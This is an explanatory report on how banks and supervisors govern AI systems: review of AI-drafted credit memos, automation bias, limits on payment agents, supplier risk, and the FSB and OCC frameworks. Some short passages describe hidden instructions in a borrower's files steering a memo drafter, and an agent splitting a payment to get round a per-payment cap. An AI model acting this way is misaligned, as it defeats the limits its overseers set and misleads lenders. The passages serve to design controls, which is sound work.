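| Supervision during action | A small team watches live counts of drafts, recommendations and retries, and can pause the tool | A jump in favourable recommendations after an update; an officer who regenerates one memo nine times | A single faulty memo that looks normal |
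| Review afterwards | A specialist with no part in the loans rereads 30 of the month's 400 memos against the full files | Omissions, and faults that many memos share | Rare faults, and any fault in time to stop the loan |

The sample size limits which flaws later review can find. A sample of 30 memos would include at least one flawed memo about four times in five if the flaw affected 5% of the month's memos, but only about one time in seven if it affected 0.5%.

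Human approval is essential before a bank makes a $40 million loan because the bank cannot easily get the money back. The loan score decides thousands of small applications, and having a person approve each one would defeat the purpose of automating them, so the bank has to rely on supervision, later review and appeals. Appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, because applicants don't appeal when the bank grants a loan it should have refused.

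### How well people catch AI errors

Suppose 2% of draft memos contain a serious error and the loan officers catch 70% of those. Of 10,000 memos, 200 contain a serious error, the officers fix 140, and 60 (0.6%) reach the committee. A second reviewer who also caught 70% would seem to reduce that to 18 (0.18%).

The figure of 18 assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. But half of the errors may be obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, and half subtle, such as a missing lawsuit. If each reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 45% of the subtle ones, the average is still 70%, and one reviewer still leaves 60 faulty memos. Two reviewers leave about 30, because both tend to miss the subtle errors.

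For the same reason, improving the model may only slightly reduce the number of faulty memos that get past the reviewer. If a new version makes none of the obvious errors, the error rate halves to 1%, but the reviewer catches only 45 of the 100 faulty memos. The other 55 get through, compared with 60 before.

The 70% is only an assumption, and experiments on professionals suggest that the true rate can be much lower. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task, designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, was to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to back. Consultants had a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet was misleading without the notes. Those who worked without GPT-4 were right 84.5% of the time. Those who used it were right about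 70% of the time, or 60% if they had also received brief training in using it. On other tasks that suited GPT-4, it made the consultants faster and improved their work.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

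People who are not experts defer to AI in a similar way. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and the option of using a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give some wrong answers. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first of three experiments was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

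None of these experiments used credit memos, and all of them included far more errors than a good system makes. The mammogram study included 12 deliberately wrong suggestions among 40 scans. If 2% of credit memos are faulty, an officer who reads 20 a month will see a faulty one about every two and a half months. Staying alert for errors this rare is probably harder, so the experiments may overstate how well an officer would catch them.

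Human review adds most when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results where people outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI outperformed people. A loan officer who has visited the borrower's factory is therefore a better check than a junior employee who compares a summary with a 300-page agreement that the model reads more reliably. As models improve, banks will find fewer tasks where reviewers have this kind of advantage.

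#### Making review work

A bank can change how officers review AI drafts. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think about a question, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI's suggestions only came with explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. Our bank could ask officers to write down the borrower's three main risks before they open the draft, though this would use some of the time the drafter was meant to save.

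The bank can also measure its catch rate by planting errors in a few drafts and then, before the committee meets, removing any that officers missed. If officers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If 2% of drafts contain an error, between 0.4% and 0.9% of memos would still be faulty after review. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the measured rate will be too high.

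The Financial Stability Board's draft also recommends investigating patterns of approval that suggest rubber-stamping, as well as frequent overrides. If 2% of the drafts from an AI tool are faulty, the chance that 200 in a row are all sound is less than 2%, so an officer who passes 200 in a row without a correction has probably missed errors. The Board recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their review. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans closed has little incentive to reject a draft, even with the ability and authority to do so.

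### Limits that need no judgement

Other controls do not depend on anyone's attention. A large insurer described in the FSB's draft combined several of them when it gave a language model to its claims staff. The supplier admitted it did not fully understand how the model reached its outputs. The insurer connected the model to its own documents, let only some of the staff use it, required a qualified person to check its output, and let none of it go directly to customers. It planned to expand the system only after more tests.

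Restrictions on data access work on the same principle. If the memo drafter can open only the current borrower's folder, an instruction hidden in that borrower's accounts cannot make it copy another client's data into the memo, even if the bank never detects the instruction. But the restriction does not prevent a hidden instruction from making the drafter describe the borrower's cash position as strong.

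A fallback procedure keeps the work going when the system fails or the bank switches it off. For example, a bank might write 100 memos a week, each taking six hours by hand or two hours with an AI drafting tool. At 35 hours a week per officer, that work needs about 17 officers without the tool and six with it. If the bank moves the other 11 to different jobs, it can write only 35 memos a week during an outage, even if its written procedure is for officers to draft memos manually. The bank would need to keep some officers in reserve and have them write a few memos by hand each month so they don't lose the skill.

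Records help a bank correct an error sooner once someone discovers it. If the supplier's update on 3 March made the drafting tool overlook missed loan conditions, and staff notice on 14 April, about 600 memos need review. A bank that stored the model version, prompt, source files and draft for each memo can identify those memos. Without the model version, staff would not know which memos the update affected.

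Shutting a system down is the last resort. The Financial Stability Board describes mechanisms that range from stopping a system completely to gradually returning its work to people. Speed matters most in trading. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute during its 2012 software failure, so waiting for a committee would take too long. A sensible rule would let any employee on duty stop the system and require a senior manager to restart it.

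### When the system acts

An error in the memo drafter's text has no effect until somebody acts on it, but when an agent can send a price or move money, its errors take effect at once unless the bank builds in a pause. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.995^100).

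People cannot approve every step an AI agent takes. Our bank's trading-desk agent might prepare 200 quotes a day, and if a trader spent ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take 33 hours. The FSB's final report therefore calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune. The bank could require approval for swaps above $50 million, for new clients, and for any product missing from the agent's list. If 12 of the day's quotes met at least one of these conditions, the checks would take two hours.

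The approval trigger needs a source of information other than the agent. If the agent misreads a $250 million swap as $25 million and the trigger relies on that figure, the trade will go through without approval. Separate software could read the amount from the client's email, or the client could confirm the terms before the trade.

Agents may also find ways around a limit while doing what they were told. An agent with a $90,000 invoice to pay and a cap of $20,000 per payment might split the bill into five payments. A daily cap on the total paid to each supplier would stop this. The FSB warns in the final report that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", and it removed a June guideline that firms should treat agents as "synthetic employees". Removing it seems right, because a bank relies on employees to know that splitting a payment is forbidden even if nobody wrote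 it down. An agent may not know this, and if a bank runs 50 copies of it, they may all make the same mistake.

Most of the June draft's other suggestions for agents restrict their access or make their actions traceable. Each agent should have its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires. To protect customers' money, firms might require two people to authorise transactions above a certain value, and have a person, not the agent, send instructions to the payment system. Logs should show which data and tools the agent used. If an agent that quotes swaps starts reading mortgage files, someone should find out why, even if its quotes are correct. DIGIT takes from the final report the case of the life insurer that tested its agents before relying on them. The case illustrates why permissions must still limit an agent after someone has manipulated it.

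The FSB does not give a dollar value for any of these limits. GFMA (2026), the trade body for large banks and dealers, had asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive. A single figure for all firms would make little sense, because $50,000 can be an ordinary payment at one firm and a year's profit at another.

Some firms have moved human approval to a stage where there is less to approve. The draft describes a large bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to block them, and the bank's fraud team reviews every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. It also helped cut fraud losses, which were more than a fifth lower in the first half of the 2026 financial year than a year earlier, though the bank does not separate the agent's contribution from other causes. The arrangement lets a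 few people oversee a system that affects millions of payments, but a bad rule that passes review will block legitimate payments until someone withdraws it.

Stopping an agent is also harder than switching off a drafting tool. If staff halt it after it has taken money from one account but before it has credited another, the shutdown causes an error. The bank needs a list of the agent's unfinished tasks and somebody to complete or reverse them.

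### Models from outside suppliers

Banks rent many of their AI systems, which limits what they can know about them. The FSB's twelfth practice covers these suppliers, building on general guidance about outside services such as the US banking agencies' 2023 text on third-party relationships. The FSB expects firms to investigate a supplier before signing, keep rights to information and audits in the contract, monitor the service, and plan for its end. For the memo drafter, the possibilities look roughly like this:

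| Demand by contract | Test from outside | Probably never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change of version, and time on the old one | Accuracy on the bank's own files | Everything in the training data |
| Limits on where the supplier processes the bank's data and what it does with them | Agreement between repeated runs | Why the model produced a particular sentence |
| Reports of incidents, and access for auditors | Resistance to hidden instructions | How the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tried |
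| Compensation for certain losses | Changes after an update | Weaknesses that the supplier has not found |

A right in the first column is useful only if the supplier respects it and the bank can tell when it does not. The bank could run the drafter every night on the same 50 files and compare fifteen facts in each with the previous night's output. If about 1% of facts normally change between runs, seven or eight of the 750 will differ. If 25 differ one night, the supplier has very likely changed something, even if it sent no notice.

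Compensation is also limited because suppliers often cap their liability, for instance at a year's fees. Under that cap, if our bank pays $600,000 a year and a fault costs it $8 million, it will bear at least $7.4 million itself. Smaller banks have little power to negotiate a higher cap with a supplier that has thousands of other customers. Credit unions cannot count on their supervisor to examine the supplier for them.

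Suppliers offer documents that fill part of the gap. A model card describes a model's data, uses and known limitations. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires an outside audit of how the supplier governs its work. Neither would show that the model can read a borrower's accounts. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that such documents are generally not written for finance, and suggests that firms, authorities and suppliers develop versions that are.

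According to the draft, some internationally active banks put purchased systems through the same process as their own, with extra steps when they cannot see how a system works. They ask suppliers for standard disclosures and respond to gaps with their own tests, outside attestations or indemnities. They also read release notes for new AI features, because suppliers can add AI to a product that the bank bought for another purpose. If the supplier of our bank's document archive adds a button that summarises files, staff may start using it as a second, untested memo drafter that nobody decided to buy.

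If the bank cannot get enough information, the FSB advises testing more before launch, beginning with low-risk uses and supervising more closely, at least for a time. If those controls are not enough, the bank may decide not to use the system.

### When many firms use the same supplier

A fault at a supplier matters more when many firms depend on that supplier. If 40 banks each use a different model, and each model has a 2% chance of failing badly in any year, an average of 0.8 banks a year will have a serious model failure, and it is very unlikely that ten will have one together. If all 40 use the same model, the average is still 0.8, but on average all 40 banks have a failure at once in one year out of 50 and none do in the other 49. Each bank's own risk assessment would look the same in both cases.

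The supply of AI is concentrated in several layers, including chips, cloud computing and the largest models, and some companies operate in more than one of them. Two banks with different suppliers may therefore depend on the same data centre. The herding that GAO describes can happen even when every system is working.

The Financial Stability Board asks firms to record which suppliers they depend on, include concentration in their continuity plans for important uses, and plan how they would switch to another supplier or to manual work. Our bank could keep a second language model ready and run it on the 200 test files every quarter, since a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. This would protect the bank against an outage or a sudden price rise, but less well against errors, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

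The campaign group Better Markets, in its *Response to Consultation*, described the draft's list of risks as comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". Concentration is largely a problem across institutions. A bank cannot see how many competitors use its suppliers, and it gains little by choosing a worse model to make the system as a whole more varied.

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the most immediate concern for the financial system. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), he urged financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The FSB's June draft recommends that firms explore joint exercises with their AI suppliers.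 In some jurisdictions, authorities can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it themselves.

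## What examiners ask for as evidence

US examiners spent much of 2026 asking banks to show that they control their AI. In June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks detailed questions during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). They asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the bank's own governance and security standards. Reuters's sources said the questions were only meant to help supervisors understand how banks use AI.

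By October supervisors were asking about more specific dangers. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The Reuters journalists relied on unnamed sources, and their account is hard to check because examinations are confidential.

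The questions that became public are mostly about access, shutdown and suppliers. None is about a system's accuracy or whether it gives the same answer twice. Examiners may well ask about those too, but people who talk to reporters tend to mention what is new.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a guide, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026). It covers AI in ordinary banking, including credit decisions, payments, customer service and trading. The guide sorts sixteen components, or areas of control that AI may affect, into six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column of the table below shows what our bank might give examiners for its AI systems.

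| Pillar | Components | Possible evidence at our bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A page stating what the memo drafter may and may not do |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The reasoning behind each system's risk tier |
| Control | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Loan officers' corrections to drafts; the agent's list of permissions |
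| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The name of each system's owner; monthly reports to management |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | The record of a shutdown drill |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results on 200 past credit files; the supplier's notices of new versions |

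Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) describes the framework as a resource for examiners that sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should tailor their work to the materiality of each use and to the bank's size and complexity. They should not treat AI as a separate risk category, so a misdirected payment is an operational risk whether a clerk or an AI agent sent it. Banks also do not need a separate statement of how much AI risk they will accept.

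The OCC's governance component is in some tension with the last of these limits. The OCC writes that the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite", according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The word "may" makes this optional, which avoids a contradiction, but a cautious bank will probably write a risk appetite statement anyway.

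The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### Models, tests, monitoring and records

The component on model risk management partly fills the gap left by SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons to do so include the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, its non-determinism, and reliance on suppliers or on continuously updated models. SR 26-2 does not cover variation between runs, so the mention of non-determinism gives examiners a reason to ask for repeat tests.

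These reasons can conflict. If the supplier of the memo drafter releases a new version every two months, the bank has reason to test more often but less time to examine each version in depth. A sensible compromise would be a short test on the 200 credit files after each release and a fuller review once a year, though examiners would have to judge whether that was enough.

The OCC applies the same sliding scale to testing, so the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. It places testing under assurance, the pillar for evidence that controls keep working, which suggests that banks should test the controls as well as the model. For instance, a bank that says it can switch off a payment agent could show the record of a drill in which staff stopped the agent at 10:04, the last payment left at 10:06, and two clerks had dealt with the 31 unfinished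 invoices by noon. A written procedure alone is much weaker evidence.

The OCC suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Suppose an agent pays 300 invoices a day, or 75,000 a year, and one in 25,000 goes to a fraudster's account. The agent is 99.996% accurate, and a monthly chart of its accuracy would look perfect. But fraudsters choose large invoices, and three payments of $400,000 would cost the bank $1.2 million a year. An alert whenever a supplier's account details change would be more useful than the chart.

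Much of the evidence consists of records. Before launch and after any material change, a bank may document:

- what the system is designed to do and not to do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it can reach, and which actions it can take
- when a human must review its work or suspend it.

The bank's inventory may then link these boundaries to an owner and to monitoring and continuity arrangements. The OCC extends data governance to the data that AI creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. Our bank would need these records to find the memos affected by a faulty update, so it has a reason to keep them whether or not an examiner asks.

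An inventory of AI tools is hard to complete. The American Banker opinion piece suggests that banks should be able to account for browser extensions and for personal accounts on work devices, and to say who is responsible if an agent's decisions turn out to be discriminatory. An examiner could check an inventory against the bank's own invoices and network records. If our bank lists 31 AI tools but its network records show staff regularly using 40, the examiner would learn more from the nine missing tools than from the bank's policy documents.

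### Tiering a drafting assistant and a payment agent

The OCC included an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Under this method, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how far the system acts in a person's place) and the degree of human oversight. A system's technical sophistication does not decide its tier. Other relevant factors include whether errors can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, and how many other systems depend on the output.

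Suppose our bank has its own low, medium and high tiers and two systems to classify. The first is a large language model that helps staff word internal notices and procedures. The second is an agent that follows a few fixed rules, paying a supplier's invoice if it is within 2% of the purchase order and falls due within three days. The agent makes 300 payments a day, averaging $8,000 each.

The bank could start with the consequences of failure. If the assistant fails, somebody circulates a badly worded notice and has to correct it. If someone loads the invoice file into the payment system twice, the agent could pay $2.4 million twice in one day. A fraudster who changes a supplier's account number in the database could collect that supplier's payments, because the agent's rules compare amounts and dates but not account numbers. Such payments are often hard to recover once the money has left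 the bank.

The next consideration is the transfer of agency. The agent starts payments without anyone's approval, while the assistant has no agency because its text has no effect until an employee uses it.

As for oversight, the employee who asked for a notice reads it before sending it, but a clerk sees the agent's payments in a report the next morning, which is too late to stop them. The assistant therefore belongs in the low tier and the agent in the high tier.

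| | Drafting assistant | Payment agent | Memo drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | A confusing notice | Up to $2.4 million a day paid wrongly | A bad decision on a $40 million loan |
| Reversible? | Yes | Often not | Not easily, once the bank has paid out the loan |
| Transfer of agency | None | Starts payments alone | Writes drafts only |
| Human oversight | The writer reads every draft | A report the next morning | An officer corrects, a committee decides |
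| Reasonable tier | Low | High | Medium or high |

The agent would pass most of the tests in the earlier sections. Anyone can read its rules, it gives the same result every time, and testing it on a few hundred invoices would show whether it applies the rules correctly. It is not a model under SR 26-2 because its rules are not based on statistical theory. Explainability and consistency make faults easier to find, but they do not reduce the damage a fault can cause.

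A change in permissions can move a system to a different tier even if the technology stays the same. If the agent only prepared each day's batch and a clerk released it, the bank might move it to the middle tier. If the drafting assistant were allowed to email customers, it would move up. The software company Certavixx Technologies argued similarly in its reply to the FSB's consultation that one large model might summarise research, recommend credit decisions to an underwriter or execute payments, and that the risk differs radically between the three. The argument is sound and close to the OCC's own, although Certavixx has products to sell.

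The memo drafter is harder to rate. The loans are large, but people review every draft, so its tier depends on how much the bank trusts that review. If the bank gives the drafter a lower tier because of the review, and then tests it less because of the lower tier, nobody may check whether the review works. The bank could avoid this by first rating the drafter as if nobody read its drafts, then lowering the tier only if tests with planted errors show that officers catch most mistakes. Examiners have reason to look closely at low ratings, since the OCC found in its earlier reviews of large banks that some had classed AI models as low risk.

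### Lists from the states and IOSCO

The September playbook that Pape described comes from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors and gives state examiners questions, documents and risk tiers. Our bank has a national charter, so those examiners will not examine it. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so it might have to explain the same system to two sets of examiners with different lists of questions and documents.

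The counterpart for securities regulators is the *AI Supervisory Toolkit*, which the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued in May 2026. IOSCO's members include the SEC and the CFTC, but it cannot require either agency to use the toolkit's questions in examinations. For a US broker, the SEC's annual examination priorities are still the better guide to what examiners will ask.

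### When a list of questions becomes an expectation

Banks may treat the OCC's framework as a set of expectations, although the OCC said explicitly that it creates none. Morrison Foerster repeats the disclaimer but advises that the framework still gives insight into what examiners may consider. A bank that knows the framework's sixteen headings in advance will probably prepare an answer for each.

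*Bank Supervision*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, describes matters requiring attention as nonbinding but influential findings. If banks spent heavily on these nonbinding findings, they may well do the same for a published list of questions.

A list could also become a requirement in practice through the legal test for an unsafe or unsound practice, which refers to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the full text of the rule that took effect two days before the framework appeared, declines to list those standards and leaves them to examiners' judgement. The agencies did agree that the standards do not require best practices, including any that examiners find by comparing similar banks.

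Suppose examiners use the framework at 50 banks, and 45 of them create an AI inventory because they expect to be asked for one. Under the rule, examiners cannot fault the other five merely for lacking a best practice. But an examiner could argue that an inventory has become a generally accepted standard because 90% of the banks have one. The agencies also intend to expect more of riskier banks, so this argument would be stronger against our bank, with $45 billion in assets, than against a community bank.

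Examiners must tell a bank the basis for a formal finding, which has to rest on "objective facts and sound reasoning", and the bank can appeal. An appeal ought to succeed if the finding faults the bank only for lacking one of the sixteen components. The easier items will probably become customary, such as an inventory, a named owner, a page on permitted use and a shutdown drill, while the more demanding ones stay open to argument. A community bank with four AI tools could prepare the easier items in a few days, but it would have good reason to object if its examiners expected a file on all sixteen components for each tool.

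### What examiners can do about a weak answer

The November rule matters most when a bank's answers are poor, because it limits formal findings to material financial harm and breaches of banking-related law. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) notes that the rule also abolishes supervisory recommendations. Examiners can still make informal observations, but these need not reach the bank's board.

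The OCC and FDIC want the rule to make examiners and banks put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, and to give boards room for business judgement. They cited the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and others, which followed from weak finances, as a reason to focus supervisors' time on financial risks. One supporter of the rule complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. In April the Federal Reserve had told its examiners not to be distracted by processes and documentation that pose no material risk.

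Opponents replied that weak policies are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that acting only once harm is likely may be too late. They also worried about unlikely events with very large costs and about risks to the financial system as a whole. The agencies answered that commenters had asserted but not demonstrated a link between policies and later losses, and that such a link did not match the agencies' own experience. They said risks to the financial system are not the focus of these powers, though banks that attend to their largest risks will make the system stronger.

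The dispute moved on to AI in the autumn. State attorneys general sent Congress a warning in September, and in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked for the higher threshold to be scrapped. That month, Anand and colleagues reported official concern that cyberattacks and rogue agents could undermine global financial stability. Some of those dangers are hard to fit into the rule. If 40 banks rent the same model, examiners at each bank have to ask whether that bank would suffer material harm, without counting the damage from all 40 failing together.

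The rule may allow more than critics think. The agencies interpret "reasonably foreseeable" to include conditions that are not the most likely. They wrote that throughout 2022, examiners could have regarded a large rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable and issued a finding to a bank vulnerable to it. By the same reasoning, it is reasonably foreseeable that a supplier will update a language model or that a criminal will hide instructions in a document, and an examiner could ask how either would affect the bank's finances.

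The agencies also accept that weaknesses in information technology can sometimes meet the test. Their example is a bank that runs operating systems the maker no longer supports, which ransomware gangs commonly exploit. Examiners are to take account of compensating controls. If our bank's payment agent sent every payment to the wrong accounts for five working days, the loss could reach $12 million, or nearly 3% of the $450 million the bank earns in a year. If the bank capped payments to new or changed accounts at $100,000 a day, a fraud that worked by changing account numbers could take at most $500,000 over the same five days. An examiner might call a $12 million loss material at a bank of this size, but could hardly say the same of $500,000. The rule gives banks a reason to keep good evidence of their limits, even though it discourages findings about paperwork.

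The agencies' case for giving less weight to documentation is reasonable for ordinary lending, where examiners can see losses in the accounts, but it is weaker for new AI systems. A payment agent that has run for six months has almost no record of losses, and mistakes by a system that drafts loan memos may take years to appear as bad loans. Until then, tests, logs and permissions are most of what an examiner can review. If the logs are missing, an examiner can usually make only an observation, unless there is reason to expect material harm.

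Examiners can also issue findings for violations of law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The OCC and FDIC plan to limit these findings to violations that, for example, form a pattern or do more than minimal harm to customers. They also will not issue findings under federal consumer financial laws to banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including ours. If our loan score produced inaccurate reasons for refusals, a formal finding on that ground would have to come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, not from the OCC as the earlier loan score example implied. The OCC could issue the finding at a national bank with $5 billion in assets.

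The new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice does not apply to individuals. The agencies kept the older standard for them because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank, and the person could then move to a smaller bank and repeat it. Morgan Lewis notes that the older standard will be easier for the agencies to meet in some cases and courts. The OCC suggests in its framework that banks name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI. In principle, the agency could then take action against the named owner of a badly run payment agent over losses too small to support a case against the bank.

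## How firms map model controls onto the guidance

Banks often prepare for examiners' questions with a control mapping, a table in which each row lists a requirement from a particular supervisory text, the control that the bank believes meets it, and the evidence that the bank keeps. For our bank's loan score, a row might start with the duty under Regulation B to give declined applicants specific reasons. The control is the software that identifies the main reasons for each refusal, and the evidence is a file of 200 refusal letters that staff traced back to the score. An examiner could repeat the tracing for ten of the letters in an afternoon.

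A complete mapping table can still misstate the guidance. One common fault is to cite a text for a requirement it does not contain. The entry "SR 26-2 requires annual validation of the memo drafter" would be wrong on two counts, because the agencies excluded generative AI and dropped the annual review. Firms can also make the opposite mistake and treat the exclusion as permission to leave the drafter untested. Ekrem N, an individual who replied to the FSB's June consultation, warned that institutions may misread a framework's scope as a statement of expectation, and called SR 26-2 the clearest current example.

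Another fault is choosing a control that doesn't measure what the firm needs to show. For example, a bank might try to show that its loan officers understand the drafter's limits by reporting that 98% of them have finished an online course, but the completion rate measures only attendance.

The last is evidence that nobody can check. An entry such as "tested in March, results satisfactory" leaves out which version staff tested, on which files, and how many errors they found. EthicAI, a British firm that assesses how organisations govern AI, told the FSB that it sees a gap between what organisations attest to and what assessors find. The firm has a commercial interest in that claim, but entries like this one make it plausible.

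### What the output-drift study measured

All three faults appear in the mapping in *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a paper that also contains useful measurements. It tests how often language models give the same output when a financial task is repeated, then matches its controls to texts from the FSB, the BIS and the CFTC. Khatchadourian and Franco both work at IBM, which makes one of the five models tested and runs watsonx.ai, the cloud service that hosted four of them.

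Each model performed three tasks. It answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages retrieved by a search program. It wrote short client updates in a fixed format with a required disclaimer. It also turned plain-English questions into SQL queries for an invented database of about 1,000 entries. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs across all models.

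Khatchadourian and Franco compared outputs using the normalised edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted two outputs as identical only if the distance was zero. The measure is strict, but it does not reflect meaning. Changing "$4.2 million" to "$4.3 million" takes one edit in twelve characters, a distance of 0.08. Changing it to "$4,200,000" takes nine edits, a distance of 0.75, although the amount is the same. They therefore also counted "factual drift", meaning any difference in the sources cited or in the numbers.

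The table shows the share of identical outputs, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. The intervals are recalculated from the counts because some of those printed in the study differ from the formula's result by up to three percentage points.

| Model (parameters) | Questions on filings, temperature 0 | Questions on filings, temperature 0.2 | Client updates, both temperatures | SQL, both temperatures |
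|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 100% (81–100) | 56% (33–77) | 100% (81–100) | 100% (81–100) |
| Granite 3 (8 billion) | 100% (81–100) | 88% (64–97) | 100% (81–100) | 100% (81–100) |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 75% (51–90) | 56% (33–77) | 100% (81–100) | 100% (81–100) |
| Mistral Medium (40 billion or more) | 56% (33–77) | 25% (10–49) | 88% (64–97) | 100% (81–100) |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 12.5% (3–36) | 12.5% (3–36) | 12.5% (3–36) | 12.5% (3–36) at 0; 31% (14–56) at 0.2 |

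The SQL task gave the most consistent results when repeated, probably because a request such as "compute total amount across all transactions" has one obvious answer. Answers to questions on filings varied most. A bank could reasonably conclude that it should test each task separately, and that prose drawn from long documents, such as our memo drafter's output, needs the most testing.

Khatchadourian and Franco also describe a simple control that many firms overlook, a fixed rule for ordering passages that a search program ranks as equally relevant. Without such a rule, the order of tied passages may change from one run to the next. The model then receives a different prompt, so even a deterministic model can give a different answer. Khatchadourian and Franco's rule sorted tied passages by section of the filing and then by passage number, so the same question always produced the same prompt.

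### From results to tiers

They then sorted the models into three tiers. Models that were fully consistent at temperature zero went into Tier 1, which they consider suitable for all regulated tasks. Models with more than half of their outputs identical went into Tier 2, which they consider suitable only for structured tasks such as SQL. GPT-OSS went into Tier 3, labelled "non-compliant". They concluded that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for work such as credit decisions and keep larger ones for experiments.

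The difference between GPT-OSS and the small models is too large to be chance, but its cause is much less certain. Khatchadourian and Franco call the inconsistency an "emergent property of model architecture" at large sizes, though they tested only one model of that size, on one cloud service. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers out of 1,000 from a model nearly twice as large after fixing the software that ran it. The same fix might have moved GPT-OSS from Tier 3 to Tier 1 without changing the model.

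The evidence for the top tier is also thin, because 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of 81%, which most people would not call full compliance. Khatchadourian and Franco repeated the tests at temperature zero with five different seeds and again found no variation. This adds little, because the software makes no random draws at temperature zero.

The study's more serious limitation, which it acknowledges, is that it measures repeatability and not correctness. One sample question was about JPMorgan's net credit losses in 2023. A model that gave the same wrong figure 16 times would qualify for Tier 1 and be recommended for credit decisions over a larger model that gave the right figure in 16 slightly different sentences. For our memo drafter, the bank would want to know how accurate both models are before giving up the larger one. All five models also date from 2025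 or earlier, so the tiers are a poor guide to the models on sale in late 2026.

### What the records can prove

For each run, the testing software stored the prompt, the output, the time, the model's settings and the sources it cited. A separate file listed the versions of the model and the surrounding software, and an identifier recorded which version of each document the model used. If our bank kept the same records, staff checking a memo from March could find the accounts as they stood then, even if the borrower had since restated them.

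The software also computes a hash of each output, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any character. If the bank stores the fingerprint out of reach of anyone who handles the memos, an examiner can confirm that the stored memo is the original. The logs are ordinary text files, though Khatchadourian and Franco describe them as immutable, so someone with permission to edit them could change a memo and compute a new fingerprint. The bank would need write-once storage or a copy that another department holds.

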